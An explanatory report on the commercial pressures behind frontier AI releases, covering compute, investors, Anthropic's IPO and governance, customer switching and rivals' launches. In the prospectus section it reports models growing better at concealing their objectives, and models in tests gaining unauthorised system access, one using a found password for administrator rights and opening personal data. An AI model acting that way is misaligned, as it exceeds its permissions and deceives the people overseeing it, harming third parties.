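Spending on computing can also slow a release. Anthropic stated in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve, and that it has underestimated its needs before. Such a lab gains less from hurrying. If it launches a popular model without enough chips, it has to turn customers away or buy capacity at short notice. Buying at short notice raised Anthropic's computing cost to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic still launched Fable 5, but planned only two weeks of access for subscribers.

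Suppliers can also disrupt a release that a lab has timed for the arrival of new computing capacity, because that capacity may come late. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products, and Forlini notes that Anthropic has warned they may serve themselves first. Smaller suppliers still have to raise money and find buildings. Anthropic's contract with Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, includes $34.9 billion that lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility.

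Because of this shortage, Anthropic currently has no trouble filling the data centres it has promised to pay for. This weakens the most common argument about commitments, that a lab has to release models to fill such data centres. The argument would become much stronger if demand were too low to fill the capacity Anthropic has ordered for 2027 and 2028.

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to choose who gets them. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve customers. That suggests that paying customers used roughly a quarter of its computing, and that most of the rest went to research and the company's own use of Claude. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this is more than the company spent on all computing, so it presumably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus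 as a plan to win by having models improve their successors. If that plan works, an hour of chip time may be worth more to Anthropic's researchers than to a customer, and a strong model may be worth more inside the company than on sale, although the company still needs customers to pay for the chips.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a lab divides its computing between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, so more for one means less for the others. Gan assumes a baseline split of 45% for customers, 50% for research into stronger models and 5% for safety, which is not an estimate of any real lab. Gan then asks how long a lab needs to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

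At the baseline, the journey takes 18 months. Halving the research share to 25% frees a quarter of all the lab's chips for customers and lengthens the journey to only 22.1 months. The delay is small partly because Gan assumes that doubling the pace of research takes four times as much computing, so halving the computing slows research by less than a third. The lab's stock of chips also doubles every six months, so a slower lab does more of the work with a larger stock.

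On these assumptions, a lab that serves many more customers loses about four months of progress, which is two thirds of the new AI model's lead in the illustrative example. Gan's model leaves customers' payments out of what labs try to maximise, so it cannot show whether the extra sales would be worth the lost progress.

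## What do investors reward, and how much control do they have?

A lab whose sales do not cover its computing bills has to borrow or sell shares. Investors can influence it by voting or by refusing to buy shares at the price it wants. Frontier labs have built strong defences against investors' votes, but they cannot make anyone buy their shares.

### How a model affects what a lab is worth

When a lab sells shares, it and the buyers must agree on a valuation, the price of the whole company. The higher the valuation, the less of the company the lab has to sell to raise the same money. The labs have made hardly any profit, so current profits can justify little of this price. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its run-rate revenue (its third-quarter sales scaled up to a full year).

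Buyers at that price are paying for future growth, so a small change in the growth they expect can greatly change what they will pay. Suppose investors want to earn 15% a year and expect the company to be worth six times its annual revenue in five years. Revenue would have to grow by about 49% a year to justify a price of $1.5 trillion today. If they expected 40% instead, the same calculation would give about $1.1 trillion. That $400 billion difference is far larger than the roughly $1 billion in profit that a two-month delay cost the lab in the earlier example. Investors therefore have more reason to care about a launch as evidence of growth than about the sales it brings forward.

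A leading model is good evidence of future sales, since many customers move to the best one available. When a lab delays a release, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is running extra tests or its new model is disappointing, so a careful lab may lose value because it looks like a struggling one. It can limit that loss by showing what the model can do without putting it on sale. Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview's abilities in April 2026 while withholding it from the public, and still raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

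The pressure takes a different form depending on who owns the lab:

- **A private lab** such as OpenAI gets a new valuation only when it sells shares, usually to a limited group of large investors. It has good reason to have a strong model ready before those talks. Investors who might join the next round have influence even if they hold no votes.
- **A newly listed lab** such as Anthropic gets a new price every trading day and has to report its results every quarter. Stock analysts compare those results with their forecasts, so a launch that slips from one quarter to the next can show up as a missed target.
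- **A unit of Alphabet or Meta** has no share price of its own. Its money comes from the parent company, whose executives decide how much of the advertising profit to spend on AI. Investors can object to the total, but they cannot sell Gemini and keep Google Search.

### Anthropic's path to the stock market

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. The public version followed on 26 October. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day.

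Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) was the largest on record. Early reports put the proceeds at about $81 billion, but the banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares. The final total was $93.5 billion, according to the company's closing statement (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought a further $26.0 billion in shares, which carry no votes.

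Investors were keen on Anthropic's IPO, though less so than many had expected. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) compares the $1.5 trillion valuation with an expected $2 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly took the company's value above $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They ended the day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

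The price then fell to about $82 before rising past $110 on 1 December. Pejic attributes the recovery to Anthropic's inclusion in a major share index and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever joins it, so the effect of the research news is uncertain. If it did help, investors were rewarding a scientific result rather than a product launch. The recovery added nearly half a trillion dollars to the company's value within about a week. Movements of that size would hide the effect of profit lost by launching one model two months late.

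The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on investors for a while. It received about $117.6 billion before fees, far more than the $70.7 billion it has to pay suppliers in the 12 months after September. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, a board should have its finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations, forecasts and pay. Anthropic has easily enough cash for such a delay.

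Pay complicates the question of investor control, because the people who decide on a release also own shares. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away the 80% of their equity they have pledged. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that other staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. The value of the rest still depended on later news. Anthropic reportedly considered launching a model before it listed, when a good impression would have been most valuable.

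### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Risk warnings take up about 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. A catastrophe involving AI could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

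Some of the warnings directly concern releases. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It added that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened a person's personal information.

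The prospectus allows for delayed releases. Sharma describes a process in which, before each release, specialists analyse how useful the model would be to cyberattackers, and management then decides case by case. The specialists' assessments may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model off general sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also allows for lower profit, stating that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

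Anthropic warned investors that safety could cost them money, but it did not commit to any particular sacrifice. If its shares fell after it postponed a launch, the warning would make it hard for an investor to argue in court that the company had hidden this risk. The warnings about catastrophe would similarly protect the company if a release went badly, so the warnings together don't favour caution over speed.

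Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal business. On that reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. An investor who bought shares on these terms has little reason to expect Anthropic to delay for long on its own.

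### Who can outvote Anthropic's investors?

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three directors, and the shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie. But according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. The trust therefore needs the committee's consent to choose most of the board.

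Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or management. If they object to a launch, they have to remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority. By then the model would probably be on sale. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members are a health charity's chief executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is empty.

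Most of the other power lies with the founders. They jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders cannot outvote that share, however many shares they buy, but they can gain influence in two ways. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

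Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. An ordinary board that distrusted Musk would still have had to accept an offer far above the company's value, whereas a public benefit corporation's board could have considered other factors. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, not the members of the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit.

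The trust agreement is even harder for outside investors to enforce. Sharma notes that to sue, they need at least 10% of the relevant votes, held continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that at least 100 venture capital firms have backed Anthropic, but none appears to own more than 5%. Several large holders would have to sue together. Investors who bought shares because of the safety commitments therefore have about as little control as those who want faster launches.

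### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. On paper, this is a more direct check on a launch than any power Anthropic's trust has.

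In other ways, the foundation is less independent than the trust. It received about 26% of OpenAI's shares in the restructuring, so the money it can give away depends on the company's value. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board.

| Arrangement | Investor demands it can block | Pressure it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replacing the trust's three directors with advocates of faster launches | Sales targets and launch dates that management sets |
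| The founders' 50.1% vote | A hostile takeover, a shareholder resolution, or investors' own candidates for the board | The founders' own wish to launch early |
| Public-benefit status | A lawsuit arguing that directors must put profit first | Directors' freedom to favour profit anyway |
| OpenAI's foundation | Replacing OpenAI's directors, or releasing a model that its safety committee has halted | The foundation's financial interest in a high valuation |

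OpenAI's history shows that formal control can give a board little power in practice. In November 2023, the nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not about a particular release, and the staff's threat probably mattered more than the investors' displeasure. Even so, the board could not use that power without risking the company.

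These arrangements can also affect how much investors will pay for shares. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), which sells research on private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0. It expected the details in the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, so the score had much further to fall than to rise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

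Investors do not necessarily discount shares with weak voting rights, though. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the better results, since founders of promising companies can probably insist on keeping it. But the figures suggest that investors will give up votes to own a company they expect to grow.

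### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed its own confidential draft paperwork for a stock market listing. In September Altman said that listing in 2026 would be ill-advised because of safety concerns, and the company now plans to list in 2027. While it remains private, OpenAI doesn't have to explain a delayed model to public shareholders every quarter, but it depends on private investors at a time when it is losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

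Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing made OpenAI's position worse because investors can now compare the two companies. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, on about 60% of Anthropic's revenue. Pejic doubts that a listing would value OpenAI at close to $1.25 trillion, the latest, already reduced valuation it has sought in private fundraising. A share sale below an earlier valuation, known as a down round, would raise less cash and damage the company's claim to be a leader. Altman, by contrast, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply.

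Safety may have been the real reason for waiting, but a company with such large losses also had good financial reasons to wait. Postponing a listing for safety's sake gives a lab more time to test its models. But if it postpones because its accounts look weak, it has to improve them before it tries again, and a successful model launch is one of the quickest ways to do that.

### What the autumn fall in AI shares did to the pressure

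On the day Anthropic began trading, the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

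*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) gives another cause, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier amid a scandal. Chip makers fared worst, with the PHLX index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026).

When share prices fall, a lab has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Investors who doubt that AI spending will pay off could ask a lab to bring in more revenue soon, which would encourage earlier and wider releases. They could instead ask it to spend less. With fewer chips, the lab would train fewer or smaller models and release them less often. It might also cut safety research, which brings in no sales.

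If share prices fell, Anthropic could respond faster by raising revenue than by cutting spending. It has already ordered most of next year's computing, so it could save little next year even if shareholders demanded it. Spending less is more realistic for 2028 and beyond, because a lab can still decline to sign new contracts for those years. The same fall in share prices could therefore speed up releases this winter and slow them down a few years later.

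Alphabet and Meta are more exposed to demands for lower spending, because they pay for many of their own data centres out of profits that shareholders could otherwise receive. But their founders hold shares with extra votes, so their other investors, too, can do little more than complain or sell.

The buyers of Anthropic's shares did not insist that it limit its spending. They invested $117.6 billion at a valuation about a quarter lower than expected, even though the company had some $900 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments. Business partners supplied $26.0 billion of that investment, and several of them, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, have a further reason not to ask for cuts because they earn money when Anthropic uses more chips.

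## How do business customers affect what is released and when?

Investors pay for growth that has to come from customers, and most of a frontier lab's large customers are businesses. These businesses affect release decisions by moving their spending, and few ask a lab to release or withhold a particular model. A lab therefore has more reason to release quickly when its customers can easily leave.

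### How companies buy models and how easily they can switch

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, usually for each token that passes through the developer interface. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists OpenAI's flagship model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5. Businesses also commonly buy access in three other ways.

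| Way of buying | What the customer pays for | How easily it can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface | Each token, often with no minimum | Quickly, once it has tested its software with the new model |
| Subscription | A regular fee for each employee | At the next renewal, if staff will accept another tool |
| Cloud marketplace | Tokens, on the bill of a cloud company such as Amazon | Easily to another model on the same cloud, less easily to one sold elsewhere |
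| Committed spending | An agreed minimum, usually in return for a discount | Slowly, because it owes the minimum even if it moves its work |

Routing services make switching even easier. OpenRouter, the largest public example, lets developers reach models from dozens of labs through one interface and send each request to a different model. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, describes routing as core infrastructure for AI software. Tunguz (2025) reported from OpenRouter's data that most models lost 60% to 70% of their users there within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better but still kept only 40% to 50%. Many of the users who left were probably just trying a model out.

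Other companies already pay more than one lab, so they can shift work from one lab's model to another's without approving a new supplier. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, tracks what its US business customers spend on AI. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI at all (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI.

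Large customers can find it much harder to leave. Rolfes (2026), in the PitchBook analyst's note *Anthropic*, reports that more than 1,000 companies were paying Anthropic over $1 million a year by June. Many programmers use Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and their employers have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and publish software. Rolfes expects a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value within six to twelve months, but the difficulty of switching to last longer.

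### What customers did after GPT-6 Astra

The launch of Astra on 3 September tested that view. Within about two weeks, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending that Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). OpenRouter's users also spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for a week, the first time this had happened in more than two and a half years.

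The Ramp figures compare two models, so they do not show that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic as a company. Anthropic earns much of its money from older or cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 made up only 11% of what companies spent with Anthropic two months after the model's launch.

Each sample also covers only part of the market. Ramp's index draws on more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a company as an adopter if it made any payment for AI that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It leaves out foreign companies and anyone who doesn't pay through Ramp. Spending is also very concentrated, with 1% of businesses supplying 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, so they may all cut back at the same time.

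OpenRouter has no record of requests that customers send directly to a lab's own interface (Tunguz, 2026). Its users have also chosen a service built for switching between models. Its data can therefore give early warning of a change in developers' preferences, but they probably overstate how quickly other customers will follow.

Later figures were better for Anthropic. In October, business spending grew 2.1% on OpenAI and 0.5% on Anthropic. In November, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% and spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%, according to *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026). Over the two months, spending on OpenAI fell about 4% and spending on Anthropic rose about 6%.

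Google passed Anthropic in spending on OpenRouter at the end of November, for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). After launching Gemini 4 Neon, Google took 51.5% of combined spending on the two companies' models, up more than ten percentage points in a week. CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that Google had already passed OpenAI. Anthropic must therefore have regained first place from OpenAI during the autumn, then lost it again. OpenRouter's head of insights attributed Google's gain more to Gemini's skill at complex coding than to its price.

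Some investors told Reuters in September that Astra was not a major threat to Anthropic, because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. Changes in each lab's customer numbers support this view. Between August and October, the share of businesses using Ramp that paid OpenAI rose by 0.8 percentage points, while the share that paid Anthropic rose by 1.0. Much of the money spent on Astra probably came from companies that were already OpenAI customers.

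New customers' preferences are far less settled. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), using Ramp's data, reported that OpenAI led Anthropic 60 to 40 in early December 2025 in spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. By mid-March, Anthropic had more than 73% of that spending. Slow switching can add to the pressure to release, because it protects a lab's existing accounts during a delay, but new customers who choose a rival in that time may stay with it for years.

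Meta is an unusual customer for Anthropic because the two companies also compete. According to people who spoke to Reuters, Meta has been among Anthropic's largest customers but is looking to use Claude less as it develops more of its own AI. Anthropic earns money by selling to Meta, but may also help a rival's engineers work faster. Releasing a new Claude model earlier might keep some of Meta's business for a while, but Meta would still be developing its own AI.

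### Demand for cheaper models

Business customers send most of their work to less capable models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, and use was growing fastest among cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. The most capable models' share of tokens had dropped from 53% in August to 45%. Some businesses told Ramp that they had set a cheaper model as the company-wide default.

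Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, make customers more sensitive to price. In October the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Nearly all of an agent's tokens are input, because it sends earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. At Astra's list price, 86,200 input tokens cost about 86 cents and 3,500 cost 3.5 cents, before the large discount for repeated text. By late November, open-weight models processed 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 31% a year earlier, though closed models still accounted for almost three quarters of spending.

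Labs have responded with low-cost releases. In October Anthropic announced Haiku 5.5, a small model, and cut prices by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Customer support teams, a likely market for such models, accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects many of these teams to prefer fast, cheap models to the most capable ones. Open models have only about 1% of business spending on Ramp, excluding those that companies run themselves, but Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which limit what larger competitors can charge.

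Cheap models have not replaced expensive ones, however. Kharazian found that models costing more than $15 per million output tokens made up 25.2% of a company's AI spending after the first month in which it spent $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21. Companies with 21 months of data are early adopters, so the rise may partly reflect how they differ from later adopters. Still, the four leading model lines from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. Kharazian now attributes falling bills mainly to price cuts at every level of quality.

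A lab could keep its best model for internal use and sell the second-best. Fable 5's 11% share suggests that this would have cost Anthropic little at first, since many of the same customers would have paid for Opus instead. The larger cost would have come in September, when Anthropic would have had only a weaker model to offer customers considering Astra.

### Why customers resist sudden changes

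A company that builds a model into its software tests the two together. It adjusts its prompts to how the model behaves and writes code that relies on answers in a certain form. A new model can be better on average and still fail at something the company needs.

Small differences in accuracy matter most in long tasks. Agents on OpenRouter averaged 112 turns per conversation in October. If an error at any turn ruined the task, a model that got each turn right 99.9% of the time would finish about 89% of tasks of that length, and one that got each turn right 99.8% of the time would finish about 80%. Few customers could detect the difference per turn in a short trial, but they would soon notice about twice as many failed tasks.

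When a lab retires a model, customers have to repeat all their tests by a deadline the lab sets. A bank may also need its risk staff to approve the replacement. Customers therefore want long notice periods and stable versions, but this seldom gives a lab reason to delay a launch, because it can run the old and new models side by side.

Business customers may object to a safety fix made after release. If a lab discovers that a released model helps with cyberattacks, it may have to add a filter at once, and the filter may block legitimate work. More testing before launch would spare customers some of these sudden changes. This gives labs a commercial reason for caution, but only about problems they would otherwise have to correct later.

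### Do buyers reward safety?

One optimistic argument is that the market will make labs careful. Businesses have reputations and data to protect, so they should prefer a lab whose models are safe, and a lab that rushes should lose sales. Anthropic seems to fit this argument, since it has the most business customers on Ramp and a reputation for putting safety first.

The argument is strongest for failures that are frequent and hurt the buyer. If an agent deletes a company's files or leaks its passwords, the company will notice and may switch to another provider. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to prevent some kinds of misalignment, such as ignoring instructions, as well as ordinary bugs.

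Market pressure to prevent accidents is weaker for rare disasters that mostly hurt people other than the customer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents involving a product's users from "non-product accidents". Trout argues that market forces and legal liability already encourage companies to prevent accidents involving users, and small risks generally, but do too little to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders. A company may also be unable to pay for all the damage it causes, which limits what it stands to lose, and buyers usually know less than the seller about how likely an accident is.

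Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent it. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so for society the safeguard is well worth its price. But if the lab has 1,000 business customers and each would bear $1 million of the damage, each customer's expected loss is only $1,000 a year, so together they would pay at most $1 million a year for the safeguard. If each customer also faces a 1 in 10 chance each year of an outage costing it $100,000, it would pay up to $10,000 a year to avoid the outage, ten times what it would pay to avoid the disaster.

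Businesses bought Astra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity and the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Some may have trusted the stronger safeguards that OpenAI added, but the skill with software that made Astra dangerous was also a reason to buy it.

Anthropic's popularity is weak evidence that buyers reward safety, because they have other reasons to choose its products. Kharazian attributes its rise to success in coding and a popular agent, and sees SpaceXAI following the same path. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, twice Anthropic's gain.

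Customers who worry about a new model have little reason to ask the lab to delay it, because they can stay on the old version while others find the faults. This protects them from most failures in their own software, but it doesn't protect outsiders who might be harmed by someone else's use of the new model.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. This would give insurers the incentive that customers lack. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would have reason to inspect a lab's precautions and charge more for a careless launch. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without a law requiring the insurance.

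## How do rivals' releases change a lab's decision?

Customers can leave a lab only when a rival offers a good enough alternative. A rival's launch shortens the time that a finished but unreleased model would be the best on the market. The lab can respond by launching sooner, cutting its price or opening the model to more people. It can't train a new frontier model in a few weeks, so a launch that closely follows a rival's nearly always involves a model that was already far along. The rival may have changed that model's release date, its price or how much final polishing it got.

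### Three earlier responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but let few outsiders use it, partly because it feared for its reputation. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that, according to a company presentation, Google would create a "green lane" for faster product reviews and reassess how much risk to accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology. Google's publicity for Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bard opened to the public on 21 March. Google had never published an earlier date for it, so outsiders can't measure how far the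 launch moved, but the reports document that the company became more willing to take risks.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", a rare case of a chief executive publicly saying that a rival had changed his company's dates. OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January that it would ship in about two weeks, so if R1 brought any launch forward, it was a later one.

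Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. In early December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed work on advertising and shopping features so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had planned to launch the model later that month but moved the date up because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for launching that week, since the model had been in development for many months. Both accounts may be true. If The Verge's sources were right, Gemini 3 brought the launch forward by less than three weeks.

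### Astra and Fable 5.2

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 began before Astra came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI published its safety assessment of Astra. 财联社's *Anthropic上新Fable 5.1！地球最强大模型也开始强调性价比* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, described Fable 5.1 as the model Anthropic had been holding back to compete with GPT-6. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic instead presented the model as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, and estimated that typical work would cost 25% less than with Fable 5.

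OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both supported it.

A week after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. The story, carried by The Straits Times, relied on three unnamed sources. One source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as it deliberated. Others described a debate about how to balance spending on new releases against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive. Anthropic declined to comment.

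Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, called it the company's answer to Astra. Anthropic cut the price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, making Fable 20% cheaper than Astra. It charged $0.20 per million tokens for repeated text that the system had already processed and stored, compared with $1 for Astra.

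OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, at $8 and $40, and cut the price of stored text by 60%, to 40 cents. OpenAI compared the model directly with Fable 5.2 in its publicity. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost.

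### What the sources establish about motive

Reuters' sources are the only direct evidence that Anthropic considered a launch because of Astra. They described a discussion, not a decision, and Reuters did not name the model. It could have been the cheaper Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic also released in October, but a new Fable fits the description of a rival to Astra much better. The phrase "answer to Astra" is Forlini's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as an upgrade with better coding, reasoning and vision, faster output and a lower price.

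The release dates add little evidence about whether Anthropic hurried. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1. The second gap was about two weeks shorter, which would fit a slight rush, but two intervals are too few to establish a normal pace. Anthropic also took more than seven weeks to launch Fable 5.2 after Reuters' report. It may have spent that time running safety tests, finishing the model or waiting for a better moment.

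Anthropic's stock market listing is another plausible reason for the timing of the Fable 5.2 launch. The company published disappointing growth figures on 2 November, launched the model a week later and began trading on 19 November. Forlini described the launch as critical to speeding up revenue growth again. A company in that position would have wanted a strong new model in early November even if OpenAI had launched nothing, although Astra had probably contributed to the need for one.

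There is better evidence that OpenAI reacted to a rival when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, at least in its pricing and publicity. It matched Fable 5.2's new input and output prices exactly. It also cited Fable 5.2's results on a public leaderboard, so it must have prepared that comparison late. Neither fact shows that OpenAI changed the launch date.

OpenAI was still changing the model during those eight days. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said it had changed a good deal over the last three or four days (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). He was answering early testers who had complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. One tester reported that days of attempted improvements had left a coding project performing worse. Sottiaux thought some reviewers had missed the late improvements. If so, they could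 have judged the finished version had OpenAI waited another week, but it chose not to. However, companies often make late fixes even without a rival to worry about, and Sottiaux did not mention Anthropic as a reason for the timing.

### How rivals entered Anthropic's safety policy

A rival's conduct can also change what a lab requires of itself before a launch, if the lab's written safety policy lets it take competitors into account.

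Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 essay on the company's governance, quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models improve faster than safeguards. According to the essay, the 2023 policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, but few people remembered that clause.

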